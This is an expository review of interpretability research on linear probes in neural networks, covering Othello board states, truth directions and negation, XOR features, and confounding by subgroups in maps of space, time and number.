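Li and colleagues also tested whether the network uses its representation of the board. They picked a square and adjusted the activations in small steps until the nonlinear probe classified the square as holding a different disc. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting as errors both the illegal moves it predicted and the legal moves it missed. In 1,000 test positions, the adjustment reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. In another 1,000 positions, which no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The training games contained no such positions, so the network must have been using the altered board rather than recalling a familiar game.

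This experiment shows that the representation matters, but it can't show whether the network tracks colours or owners. At any one step, turning a black disc white also changes its owner, so the two edits are the same.

Nanda and colleagues' experiment is more informative on this point. They added the linear probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations, without step-by-step adjustment. The same direction has to work whether black or white is to move, and a colour direction could not do that if the network codes discs by owner. Their method left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the nonlinear method and 2.72 with no intervention. When they removed a disc by adding the direction for "empty", their method left 0.02 errors, compared with 0.11 for the nonlinear method.

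Hazineh and colleagues intervened in one layer at a time. They took a position with two possible next moves, played one, and changed the activation so that the probe's output matched the board the other move would have produced. If the network used the board at that layer, its predictions should have resembled those for the other move. This happened mainly in the middle layers and early in the game. Intervening in the last two layers had no effect, even though the probe was 99.5 percent accurate there, so the network had apparently finished using the board by then. A linear probe could also decode the board from a one-layer network, but changing the encoded board did not affect that network's predictions.

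The evidence about the end of the game is less clear. Hazineh and colleagues suggest that the network then relies on simpler statistical patterns because few moves remain possible. Nanda and colleagues found some support for this. From around move 30, the network sometimes identified the right set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probe could read the whole board correctly. However, their interventions in 1,000 late-game positions still reduced the number of errors to 0.112. The board therefore seems to affect late moves too, perhaps alongside a shortcut.

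### Truth and the word "not"

The second case uses *cities*, a dataset that Marks and Tegmark built from sentences of the form "The city of Bhopal is in India", some of which name the wrong country. They made a second dataset, *neg_cities*, by inserting "not" into each sentence, which makes the true sentences false and the false ones true. Bürger and colleagues combined these with datasets on five more topics, each with a negated copy: Spanish words, the symbols of chemical elements, classes of animals, the home countries of inventors and general scientific facts.

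In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a nonlinear probe on affirmative statements, and it separated true ones from false ones with high accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann then found that this kind of probe failed on negated statements. According to Bürger and colleagues, Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probe had learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not elsewhere. Marks and Tegmark found that a linear probe trained on both affirmative and negated sentences did generalise to both kinds on other topics. This result did not show whether the network has one direction for truth or a different one for each kind of sentence.

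The problem has the same structure as the one in Othello. Whether a sentence is true depends on two simpler properties, its polarity and its match, which is whether the city and the country belong together.

| Sentence | Truth | Polarity | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France. | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| The city of Paris is in Japan. | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| The city of Paris is not in France. | −1 | −1 | +1 |
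| The city of Paris is not in Japan. | +1 | −1 | −1 |

If each variable is coded as +1 or −1, a sentence's truth is the product of its polarity (affirmative or negated) and its match (whether its content, ignoring any negation, fits the facts). Similarly, a game piece's colour is the product of which player is to move and whether the piece belongs to that player. Among affirmative sentences, truth and match are identical, so a probe trained only on those may learn either. If it learns match, it will rank false negated sentences above true ones.

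### Two directions for truth

Bürger and colleagues proposed that two directions are at work. They modelled each activation as

activation = dataset average + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

where τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true for both kinds of statement. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, does the same for affirmative statements but reverses for negated ones. In the three-direction model, t_G is a·u and t_P is c·w, while the dataset averages absorb the effect of polarity itself.

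They estimated both directions by least squares, using equal numbers of statements from each dataset, and tested them on held-out topics. In LLaMA3-8B, t_G separated true from false statements with an AUROC close to 1 for both polarities. A probe trained only on affirmative statements finds t_G + t_P instead, so it fails on negated statements, which separate along t_G − t_P.

To count the dimensions involved, Bürger and colleagues subtracted each dataset's average from its activations, averaged the results separately for true and false statements, and looked for the directions in which these averages varied most. With affirmative statements alone, one direction accounted for about 60 percent of the variation. With affirmative and negated statements, two directions accounted for more than 60 percent, and they nearly matched t_G and t_P (cosines of 0.98 and 0.97). Adding German translations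 and statements joined by "and" or "or" did not produce a third important direction. The researchers found a similar pair of directions in other models from the LLaMA, Gemma and Mistral families.

Two of their other results show that this account is incomplete. When they removed both directions from the activations, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it no longer worked on other topics. The network therefore also has features that correlate with truth only within a topic. For comparisons such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven", true and false statements differed along t_G but not along t_P, so t_P is not involved in every statement. The researchers claim only that truth has at least two dimensions.

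Polarity also has its own direction, separate from both t_G and t_P. Bürger and colleagues trained a classifier to find this direction and used it to adjust the threshold of their lie detector. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) gives causal evidence for such a direction. It took a negation direction from English sentences and tested it on the activations for sentences in four languages. Depending on the model and language, adding the direction reversed the polarity in 48 to 100 percent of cases, and subtracting it did so in 77 to 99 percent.

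### Differences between models

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argued that the failure across negation comes from the language model, not the probe. For eight Llama models, they trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about each of Bürger and colleagues' six topics and tested them on the negated versions. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5.

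| Model | Topics on which the probes generalised |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 of 6 |

The differences between the four kinds of probe became negligible in the more capable models. Bao and colleagues conclude that these models represent truth more consistently, and that simple probes can find the representation when it is consistent.

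However, an AUROC above 0.5 doesn't show that the interaction is absent. In the three-direction model, a probe trained on affirmative statements beats chance on negated ones whenever a is larger than c, even if the interaction is almost as strong as the general effect. Bao and colleagues therefore mainly measured which of the two effects is larger.

They also used only one layer per model, chosen for how well it separated true from false statements. If the balance between a and c changes with depth, a model could pass or fail because of which layer they chose.

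### Changes across layers

The balance changes with depth. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe on the *cities* statements at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it on the negated versions. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new affirmative statements. Between layers 4 and 10, however, their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above every true one. In the middle layers, the probes worked well on both kinds of statement.

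They then measured how much of the variation related to truth lay along each of Bürger and colleagues' two directions.

| Layer | Share along t_P | Share along t_G |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.38 | about 0.1 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 |

By layer 16, t_G accounted for more of the variation and t_P had faded. Bürger and colleagues had studied layer 12 of a closely related model, where the two directions are equally strong. Poulis and colleagues therefore argue that the two-dimensional subspace reflects a transition in the network's processing rather than a universal property of truth.

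The way researchers choose a layer may have made it easier to mistake the transition for a permanent structure. Bürger and colleagues picked the layer that best separated true statements from false ones. Both t_G and t_P add to that separation within a dataset of a single polarity, so this rule tends to favour layers where both are strong.

The balance at layer 12 may also explain Bao and colleagues' mixed result for Llama-3.1-8B, since they used layers 12 and 13. When a and c are about equal, a probe trained on affirmative statements should perform close to chance on negated ones, and small differences between topics would determine which topics pass. More capable models may complete the transition in earlier layers, but neither study tested this.

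As in Othello, the early layers look much simpler when the label is changed, here from whether the sentence is true to whether the city and country match. In negated sentences, the match is always the opposite of truth, so a probe with an AUROC of 0 for truth has an AUROC of 1 for the match. The early-layer probe from Poulis and colleagues is therefore an excellent detector of whether the city and country belong together, in both affirmative and negated sentences. Unlike the Othello network, this one also has a consistent direction for the original label in its later layers.

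The wording of the prompt can also change the direction a probe learns. Poulis and colleagues trained new probes on the same statements after adding the question "Is the following correct?" before them and the word "Answer" after them. For the simple factual statements, the new directions were almost at right angles to the old ones. Part of the change came from the extra text alone, because a meaningless sentence of the same length also turned the directions, though by less.

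### A two-by-two test

Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, tested the two-direction account on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. He wrote each fact in four versions, true and false, affirmative and negated, so that truth and polarity were exactly balanced. He computed the truth direction for each polarity as a difference of means and tested the directions on held-out facts.

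The direction from affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction, which is proportional to the sum of the two separate directions, reached 0.954 on negated statements. The cosine between the separate directions was −0.415. If t_G and t_P are at right angles, the formula (a² − c²)/(a² + c²) implies that c is about 1.6 times a. At this layer, about halfway through the model, the interaction was still stronger than the general effect.

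Vicidomini also tried to find the second direction without using polarity labels. He took pairs of true and false sentences of both polarities, subtracted the activations within each pair, and calculated the direction in which the differences were largest. It had a cosine of 0.959 with t_P and 0.157 with t_G. In his view, this recovers the polarity direction "from geometry alone". But the difference within a pair is proportional to t_G + t_P for affirmative sentences and t_G − t_P for negated ones, so the calculation will tend to pick whichever of the two vectors is longer. The result confirms that t_P was the stronger direction at that layer, but it is little evidence of what t_P represents.

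He also found that a second dimension did not help classify facts when all the statements were affirmative. On 45 pairs of well-known facts, one dimension gave an AUROC of 0.938 and two gave 0.931. This would hold under any account of t_P, because in affirmative statements t_G and t_P always change together and form a single line.

### What the second dimension represents

Researchers disagree about how to describe t_P. Bürger and colleagues treat it as part of the model's representation of truth. Vicidomini calls it the polarity direction and says it appears only when the data include both polarities. Poulis and colleagues consider it a feature of an intermediate stage, but also say early probes mainly capture polarity.

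A position along t_P gives the product of truth and polarity, which is the match, so the description in terms of polarity can't be literally right. All affirmative sentences have the same polarity, so a direction that encoded only polarity could not separate the true ones from the false ones, and t_P separates them very well. t_P does not encode truth alone either, since the true sentence "Paris is in France" and the false sentence "Paris is not in France" fall on the same side.

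A network would plausibly compute the match as a step towards truth. It could first determine whether Paris and France belong together, then reverse the answer if the sentence contains "not". The layer order in Poulis and colleagues' study fits this, because t_P is strong in earlier layers and t_G takes over in later ones. The number comparisons may fit too, since a network has no stored association between fifty-one and sixty-seven.

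*Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) proposes a similar mechanism for the related task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The model first identifies whether the two sentences describe the same event, then whether they have the same polarity, and combines the two. To find these intermediate variables in Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini Instruct, the study searched for parts of the activations that change the answer as the hypothesis predicts. The results support the hypothesis, and the representations it found carried over to other forms of negation. The evidence for single statements is indirect because comparing two sentences is a different task from judging one.

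The early direction could also reflect how probable the text is, which would be simpler than checking the facts. The correlations Marks and Tegmark report between truth and text probability reverse in the same way when a sentence contains "not". A network that represented only how expected "France" is after "Paris" would produce much the same pattern, and the *cities* sentences can't distinguish the two explanations.

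The current evidence best supports the view that the match is an intermediate stage, but no one has yet shown that the network computes truth from it. The figures for the two directions at each layer come mainly from one model, and all the evidence on single statements is correlational. A direct test would be to reverse t_P in an early layer and see whether t_G also reverses in later layers. If it did, the match would be a step in computing truth; if not, it would be only a by-product that appears first.

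## Can a variable that never varies in the training data distort a probe?

A variable that is constant in the training data can distort a probe, even though it can't be correlated with the label there. For example, polarity was constant in the training data of the truth probes that failed on negated statements. Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, argued that almost any property of a text could have the same effect as polarity.

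### The argument

The argument grew out of a disagreement between Marks and Rohin Shah, who had suggested that language models often represent the XOR of two features even when it has no obvious use. Marks found this implausible and ran experiments to refute it, but the results supported Shah. Both counted a feature as linearly represented if a linear probe could classify it accurately, whether or not the network used it.

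Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on sentences about geography. In the earlier three-direction model, let y be truth and let n be +1 for geography and −1 for everything else. Since n is +1 throughout the training data, y·n equals y. The interaction direction w then separates true sentences from false ones just as the truth direction u does, so training on these data does not favor u over w.

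Marks points out that the probe will learn a mixture of the two directions rather than pick one at random. This mixture is the within-subgroup direction, a·u + c·w. In the other subgroup, the within-subgroup direction is a·u − c·w. The separation along the probe's direction is therefore proportional to a² + c² in the training subgroup and to a² − c² in the other.

The table shows what this does to accuracy when a = 2 and the noise has variance 1.

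| Strength of the interaction (c) | Accuracy in the training subgroup | Accuracy in the other subgroup |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 1 | 98.7% | 91.0% |
| 1.5 | 99.4% | 75.8% |
| 2 | 99.8% | 50.0% |
| 3 | over 99.9% | 8.3% |

As the interaction grows, the probe's accuracy in the training subgroup rises, because the interaction gives it a second signal. In the other subgroup, its accuracy falls to chance, and then its predictions reverse. A test on new sentences about geography would therefore give the highest score to the probe that does worst in the other subgroup.

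Even a little variation in the training data helps. If a quarter of the sentences in each class come from the other subgroup, the component of the difference of means along w halves. The separation in the other subgroup is then proportional to a² − c²/2, so the probe falls to chance there only when the interaction is 1.4 times as strong as the general effect.

### How small a change would be enough?

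Marks concluded that if XORs were as strong as basic features, even a minor change in the data should make probes fail completely. This conclusion follows when only one variable is constant in training. When several are constant, whether it follows depends on whether the network also represents XORs of three or more features.

If ten variables are constant in training, and the label interacts with each one separately as strongly as its own general effect, the probe learns the sum of eleven equally strong directions. When one variable changes, one direction reverses and the other ten stay the same, so the cosine between the old and new sums is 9/11, or 0.82. But if the network represents the XOR of the label with every combination of the ten variables, there are 1,024 directions, and changing any one variable reverses half of them. A change in one variable reduces the probe to chance only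 in this second case.

A network can't represent all of these XORs when there are many features. One reader of the post used a theorem by Forster to prove that making every XOR of N independent binary features linearly separable takes at least about 2^(N/2) dimensions. LLaMA-2-13B, the model Marks tested, has 5,120 dimensions per layer, which is too few for 25 features.

### Alice, Bob and the word "not"

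Marks used the *cities* statements and their negated versions, 1,500 of each. He put "Alice:" in front of half the statements and "Bob:" in front of the rest, and gave each statement and its negation the same name. He took the layer 14 activation at the final full stop and trained logistic regression probes on 80 percent of the data. The training set had fewer examples than the activation had dimensions, so only the accuracy on the remaining 20 percent is informative.

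Probes could read the name, the presence of "not" and the truth of the statement. They could also read the XOR of the name and "not", which is true for "Alice" without "not" and for "Bob" with it. Marks chose this combination because he could think of no reason for a language model to compute it. After he subtracted the average activation of each polarity, probes could no longer read "not", but they could still read the XOR. He got similar results with the names at the end of the sentence, and with random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed". In every case he tried, some linear probe classified the XOR perfectly or almost perfectly.

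However, a truth probe trained only on "Alice" statements also worked well on "Bob" statements, though a probe trained on statements without "not" did worse on statements with it. Marks therefore had evidence that XORs were readable and that probes often transfer anyway, despite an argument that readable XORs should ruin transfer.

The three-direction model is consistent with both results, because how well a probe can classify an XOR depends on the ratio of c to the noise, while transfer depends on the ratio of c to a. If a is 20, c is 4 and the noise has variance 1, a probe along w classifies the XOR with over 99.9 percent accuracy. A truth probe trained in one subgroup still transfers almost perfectly, because the truth directions within the two subgroups have a cosine of 0.92.

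The contrast between the two transfer tests also makes sense. The XOR of truth and "not" encodes whether the city and country match, which is useful for a network to compute, so a large c is unsurprising. The XOR of truth and the speaker's name has no obvious use when the names don't indicate who is reliable.

As with Bao and colleagues' results, good transfer shows only that the interaction is weaker than the general effect. A stricter test is whether the probe's output stays the same across subgroups. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) proves a result about probes whose output depends only on whether a concept has a certain value. If such probes exist for every concept, the embeddings must be sums of one vector per concept, at least within the space that the probes read, so there is no interaction in that space.

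Poor transfer doesn't show that there is an interaction, either. If the constant variable's own effect overlaps with the probe's direction, all the new sentences may land on one side of the threshold, making accuracy 50 percent on balanced data even though the ranking is still perfect. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025), for example, linear probes for whether a question is answerable were about 90 percent accurate on data from their training source but could fail on other datasets. We can't tell from accuracy alone whether the answerability direction reversed or the scores merely shifted. An AUROC well below 0.5 is much better evidence of an interaction.

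### The 75 percent baseline and the shuffled network

A probe for an XOR can reach 75 percent accuracy even if the activations don't represent the XOR. If the four combinations of name and polarity are equally common, a probe that detects "Alice" or "not" is wrong only when both are present. In general, the baseline accuracy is 100 percent minus the share of the rarest combination. The AUROC baseline is still 0.5 in the balanced case, because this probe gives equal scores to the two combinations in which the XOR is true, and scores one of the other two higher and the other lower.

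Marks used this baseline to test whether XORs appear just because activations have thousands of dimensions. He shuffled the entries within each of LLaMA-2-13B's weight matrices, which destroys what the model has learned but preserves many statistical properties of the weights. In the shuffled network, probes could still identify the name and the word "not", but the probe for their XOR was at most 75 percent accurate.

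Shuffling the weights removes the XOR, so the architecture and the scale of the weights are probably not enough to produce it for these inputs. This doesn't mean that training favored the XOR itself, which could be a by-product of learning a good general representation. One commenter objected that such a representation should make many different functions of the input easy to read, and that nobody would expect a shuffled network to have one.

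The result may also depend on the inputs. Fabien Roger passed artificial vectors of +1s and −1s through ten random layers and found that XORs were not readable when each feature appeared only once, but became readable when the input contained many copies of each. Text is often redundant in this way, so a random network might produce XORs for other features.

Readers also noticed that some probes on the shuffled network scored well below 50 percent, which should not happen with a fair test. Marks traced this to the dataset's small size. If half of the statements about India are true and the training set happens to get more of the true ones, the test set must get more of the false ones. A probe that has learned to associate India with truth will do worse than guessing. He reran the probes on a second dataset of 10,000 inputs as a check.

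### Attempts to repeat the result

Commenters reported two other tests, with weaker results. One used an unnamed internal model and 100,000 Amazon reviews, each with "Alice" or "Bob" added in front. Probes classified the name and the sentiment with more than 90 percent accuracy, but reached at most 75 percent on their XOR, no better than the baseline. The commenter had low confidence in this result. The other test used Pythia-70m, a very small language model, at different points in its training. The XOR probe beat 75 percent only in the last layer, and only at training step 16,000.

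These informal tests differ from the original in model, data and features, so they don't refute it, but they count against the strongest version of the claim, that any two readable features have a readable XOR.

### Why basic features might be stronger

In Marks's own data, basic features seem to vary more than XORs do. He ranked directions by how much the activations varied along them. The presence of "not" was visible along the first direction and the name along the third, but their XOR was visible only from about the sixth onwards. He considered several explanations for this gap but was not satisfied with any of them.

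Marks gave the most weight to the explanation that the network computes many other features, each weakly correlated with some combination of the two. Suppose a network has one feature for the first name "Michael", another for the surname "Jordan" and a third for the basketball player Michael Jordan, which is on only when both names are. With each feature coded as 0 or 1, the first plus the second minus twice the third equals the XOR of the two names. For an arbitrary pair such as "Alice" and "not", no single feature would be on only when both are, but a probe could combine weak signals from hundreds of features. Marks saw a problem with this explanation, because near-perfect accuracy would require either a great many such features or a few with very little noise.

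Another commenter proposed that the network computes each feature slightly differently when the other is present. Attention heads have limited attention to distribute, so a head that brings in information about one feature may bring in less about another. This systematic difference is the interaction term in the three-direction model. It would normally be small compared with the feature, which would explain both why the XORs are readable and why transfer is good.

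Something like this happens in a toy network from *Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025). The network had 1,000 neurons and 100 on-off inputs, three of which were on at a time. Newgas trained it to compute, for every pair of inputs, whether both were on. Each neuron ended up giving every input one of two weights, one positive and one negative. Any pair of inputs therefore divides the neurons into four kinds, according to the weights they give the two inputs. A weighted sum of the four kinds can reproduce any function of the pair, including the XOR, which the network was never trained to compute.

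A probe needs larger weights to read the XOR than to read a single input. In Newgas's worked example, the squared weights on the four kinds of neuron add up to about 46 for a single input and 267 for the XOR. Most training methods for probes penalise large weights, so Newgas expects them to favour the single input, though some penalties can reverse this preference.

In the same example, we can calculate the difference of means for one input while the other is off, and again while the other is on. The two directions have a cosine of 0.79, ignoring noise from the other 98 inputs. By this rough estimate, the interaction is about a third as strong as the input's general effect, so a probe trained with the other input always off should still rank examples well when that input is on. In an earlier post, *Computational superposition in a toy model of the U-AND*, Newgas also predicted that probes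 would transfer, but noted that there was no solid example of this kind of circuit in a real language model.

A weak interaction can still mislead a classifier if the noise along it is also weak. With linear discriminant analysis, the separation in the new subgroup depends on a² and c², each divided by the noise variance in its own direction. Suppose the general effect is a = 1 and the interaction is c = 0.5, with noise standard deviations of 1 and 0.4 in their respective directions. The two terms are then 1 and 0.25/0.16, or about 1.56. Because the second is larger, the classifier ranks the new subgroup backwards. The difference of means still ranks it correctly.

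### Is this a new problem?

Marks considered this a qualitatively new reason for probes to fail, because it doesn't require the basic features to be correlated in the training data. One commenter replied that it is an ordinary spurious correlation under another description, since the XOR is perfectly correlated with the label in the training data. Marks accepted that description but thought the practical problem was different. A researcher can list likely confounds, such as topic or length, and balance them, but can't list every Boolean function of every feature in a language model. Both agreed that the danger is much smaller if XORs are generally weak.

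Studies of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-1.5B found layers where the interaction with polarity was stronger than the general effect, so the evidence for polarity extends to newer models. For arbitrary pairs of features, the direct evidence still comes mainly from LLaMA-2-13B, released in 2023, and from the informal tests in the comments. This work does not measure how strong such interactions are in current large models, or whether they grow or shrink with scale. A researcher could measure this without much difficulty by training a probe in each subgroup, comparing the two directions and reporting the AUROC in both subgroups, for many unrelated variables and at every layer.

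## Is a map or a curve in the activations a fact about the feature or about the groups?

When the label is continuous, such as a city's latitude, a year or the size of a number, pooling subgroups can change the probe's direction. It can also create a slope, map or curve that no single subgroup contains, or hide one that they all contain.

### Splitting a trend into two parts

Suppose a researcher has a label x and a quantity z calculated from the activations, such as a probe's output, for inputs from several subgroups. The pooled slope belongs to the straight line that best predicts z from x in the pooled data. It is a mixture of two other slopes. The between-group slope describes how the subgroups' averages of z change with their averages of x. The within-group slope describes what is left after subtracting each subgroup's averages from its own data. If s is the share of the variance of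 x that lies between subgroups, then

pooled slope = s × between-group slope + (1 − s) × within-group slope

In the following invented data, x is the difficulty of a sentence and the subgroups are languages.

| Language | x | z |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 6, 7, 8 |
| B | 2, 3, 4 | 3, 4, 5 |
| C | 3, 4, 5 | 0, 1, 2 |

Within every language, z rises by 1 when x rises by 1. From one language's average to the next, z falls by 3 when x rises by 1. Half of the variance of x lies between languages, so the pooled slope is 0.5 × (−3) + 0.5 × 1 = −1. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. With the same values of x, other combinations of slopes create a trend or hide one:

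| Within-group slope | Between-group slope | Pooled slope | Effect of pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | Creates a trend |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | Hides a trend |
| 1 | −3 | −1 | Reverses a trend |

A correlation splits in a similar way, but the weights also depend on z. If s_x and s_z are the shares of variance that lie between subgroups, then

pooled correlation = √(s_x·s_z) × between-group correlation + √((1 − s_x)(1 − s_z)) × within-group correlation

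In the table of languages, s_x is 0.5 and s_z is 0.9. The pooled correlation is therefore −0.67 + 0.22 = −0.45, although the correlation within each language is 1.

Whether to report the within-group part depends on the claim. If the claim is that z tracks the difficulty of individual sentences, differences between languages are a confound. But latitude varies mostly between countries, so removing all differences between countries also removes most of the variation in latitude.

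### Difficulty in fifteen African languages

Ogunade (2026), in *Structure, Association, and Decision Value*, found that pooling had created one correlation and hidden another. The models classified 9,000 sentence pairs in 15 African languages by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Ogunade wanted to use activations to predict how much a larger model would raise the probability of the correct answer for each pair.

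Two of the statistics describe the activations of all the tokens in an example. Angular dispersion measures how much these activations differ in direction, and effective rank measures how many dimensions they spread over.

| Statistic | Share of variance between languages | Pooled correlation with the gain | Correlation within languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angular dispersion, layer 8 | 76% | 0.296 | 0.061 |
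| Effective rank, layer 12 | 4% | −0.009 | −0.127 |

Someone choosing between these statistics by their pooled correlations would keep angular dispersion and discard effective rank, although effective rank has the stronger relationship within languages.

The formula for correlations fits the first row. About 13 percent of the variance of the gain lies between languages, so the between-language correlation has a weight of about 0.31. That correlation would have to be about 0.87 to produce the pooled figure, which is high but possible. The second row is harder to explain, because only 4 percent of the variance of effective rank lies between languages. The weight is therefore just 0.07, and even a perfect correlation between the languages' averages would raise the pooled figure only to about −0.05. Ogunade's correlations use ranks and also control for the smaller model's confidence, the number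 of tokens and how finely the tokenizer splits words. The last of these is likely to differ between languages, so some of the change probably comes from applying the controls to pooled data.

Ogunade also tested whether a statistic's between-language share predicts how much pooling distorts its correlation. Across 27 combinations of statistic, model and layer, the correlation between the two was 0.415, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from −0.031 to 0.737, and one model accounted for most of the effect. The formula gives reason to expect a loose relationship, because the distortion also depends on how the gain varies between languages and how the averages line up.

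Subgroups also affect error bars. Two of the models differed in accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. When Ogunade resampled individual examples, the interval for this difference was 0.9 to 3.5 points, which excludes zero. Resampling languages first, and then examples within them, gave −3.5 to 8.3, which includes zero. The wider interval is the right one for a claim about African languages in general, because the 9,000 examples come from only 15 languages.

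### A map of the world in Llama-2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of 39,585 places through Meta's Llama-2 models. They took the activation at the last token of each name and trained ridge regression probes to predict the place's latitude and longitude. In the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, the probes reached an R-squared of 0.911 on new places, and their predictions formed a recognisable map of the world. Nonlinear probes did only slightly better, at 0.926.

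Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a probe could produce this map even if the model didn't represent coordinates. Suppose the model has a separate direction for each country and nothing finer. To predict latitude, the probe can weight each country's direction by the latitude of the country's centre, and it can do the same for longitude. It would then place every French city at the centre of France. The probe would have learned the countries' locations from its training labels rather than from the model.

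The R-squared of such a probe equals the share of the variance in coordinates that lies between countries. If that share is 90 percent, the probe scores 0.9 without any information about where a place is inside its country. The spelling of a place's name can also contain some information about its location.

Gurnee and Tegmark's second dataset counts against the simplest version of this explanation. It contains only places in the United States, so country membership can't help the probe, yet the R-squared was still 0.864. But the probe could be using state membership instead.

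They therefore trained new probes with a whole block of data left out, such as one country or one state, and tested them on that block. They measured the proximity error, which for each place is the share of places whose predictions land closer to its true location than its own prediction does. Random predictions score 0.5. The table gives the averages for the largest model, including three datasets whose labels are dates.

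| Dataset | Block left out | Error with the block in training | Error with the block left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| United States | State | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Deaths of historical figures | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| News headlines | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

If the probes had relied only on a separate direction for each country, they would have had no basis for placing a missing country. Their error more than doubled but stayed far below 0.5. The probes put missing countries in roughly the right direction but at the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this "weak evidence" that the model has spatial features of its own and that the probe memorises how to convert them into latitude and longitude. They add that a hierarchy of yes-or-no features that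 cross national borders could produce the same result. For example, a model with features for "Andean" and "Spanish-speaking" would place a missing Peru near Ecuador and Bolivia.

The test is also a weak check of positions inside a country. If a probe put every French place at the centre of France, its proximity error would still be low, because most of the world's places are much further away. The within-group slope is more informative. A researcher could train the probe without France, then check whether predicted latitude rises with true latitude among French places. An error in the position of the whole country wouldn't affect that slope.

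The evidence for a graded representation is better for time than for space, since leaving out a century barely changed the error. However, most left-out centuries have a neighbour on each side, so a probe can interpolate along a line more easily than across a map. When a New York borough was left out, the error came close to chance, which suggests that much of the probe's original success there depended on having seen the borough.

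A separate test left out one type of item, such as all the books. For songs, films and books, the error rose from 0.159 to 0.271, but the probe still ordered the dates well. Gurnee and Tegmark attribute the error to a shift, because the types are distributed differently over time. The probe kept the within-group trend but misjudged the missing group's average.

### Numbers that rise together

A continuous nuisance variable can rise and fall with the label. Countries with large populations tend to have large areas, and people born later start their careers later. *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models* (Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues, 2025) trained a probe on activations for questions about one such attribute and measured how well it predicted another. A probe trained on the year a person started work predicted birth years better than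 a probe trained on birth years did.

To separate the two attributes, they used the partial correlation, which measures how closely two variables are related once a third is held fixed. For a probe's output p, its intended label y and another attribute n, it is

r(p, y given n) = (r_py − r_pn·r_yn) / √((1 − r_pn²)(1 − r_yn²))

Suppose a probe's output correlates at 0.8 with its own label and at 0.9 with the other attribute, and the label and that attribute correlate at 0.9 with each other. Controlling for the other attribute, the partial correlation between the output and its label is (0.8 − 0.81)/0.19, or about −0.05. The probe looks accurate even though its output contains nothing specific to its label.

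In Llama 3.1 8B, the probe for starting work had a partial correlation below 0.2 with its own label and above 0.4 with birth year. The probe for birth year was more specific, with partial correlations above 0.3 with its own label and below 0.2 with starting work. The probe for population was also more specific than the one for area. Takagi and colleagues conclude that the model stores the more prominent attribute more strongly and that the less prominent one overlaps with it.

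### Is the number line logarithmic?

Larger numbers also tend to have more digits. AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, reported that language models place numbers on a compressed line, with small numbers further apart than large ones, much as people are thought to do. They gave models prompts that required copying a number and recorded the activation just before the answer. They then used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the activations vary most, and compared the numbers' positions along it.

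The numbers came in groups around powers of ten, such as 81 to 120 and 981 to 1,020. AlQuabeh and colleagues used the groups' average positions to calculate a ratio for how the steps between groups change. A ratio of 1 means equal steps from each power of ten to the next, as on a logarithmic line, and a lower ratio means stronger compression. The ratio was 0.54 in Pythia-2.8B, 0.58 in GPT-2 Large, 0.83 in LLaMA-2-7B, 1.05 in Mistral-7B, and 1.14 and 1.33 in two newer Llama models.

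These steps are between-group differences, and each step to a higher power of ten also adds a digit. A network that recorded only a number's digit count would produce a perfectly logarithmic line through the group averages. To check for such effects, AlQuabeh and colleagues repeated the analysis with random strings of letters, matched to the numbers by length in tokens. In two of the six models, the strings also formed an ordered, compressed line. The rank correlation with the expected order was 0.89 for letter strings in both Pythia-2.8B and Mistral-7B, compared with 0.94 and 0.96 for numbers. In GPT-2 Large, it was only 0.11 for letter strings, so length is a less likely explanation there. In every model, the line accounted for more of the variation among numbers than among letter strings.

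The compression also depended on the projection method, so the reported curve is partly a product of the researchers' choice. When AlQuabeh and colleagues used partial least squares, which finds directions that predict the number's value, every model had a ratio above 1. They argue that this method distorts the spacing by fitting the target. That is plausible, because predicting the raw value mostly means separating the largest numbers from the rest when values span several powers of ten.

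### Digits and strings

Levy and Geva (2024) found that the digits themselves matter. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, they trained probes to map each digit of a number to a point on a circle, with 9 next to 0. For numbers up to 2,000, these probes recovered every digit correctly 91 percent of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92 percent in Mistral 7B. Probes for digits in most other bases rarely exceeded 20 percent, and a probe that mapped the whole number to a single circle was right less than 1 percent of the time.

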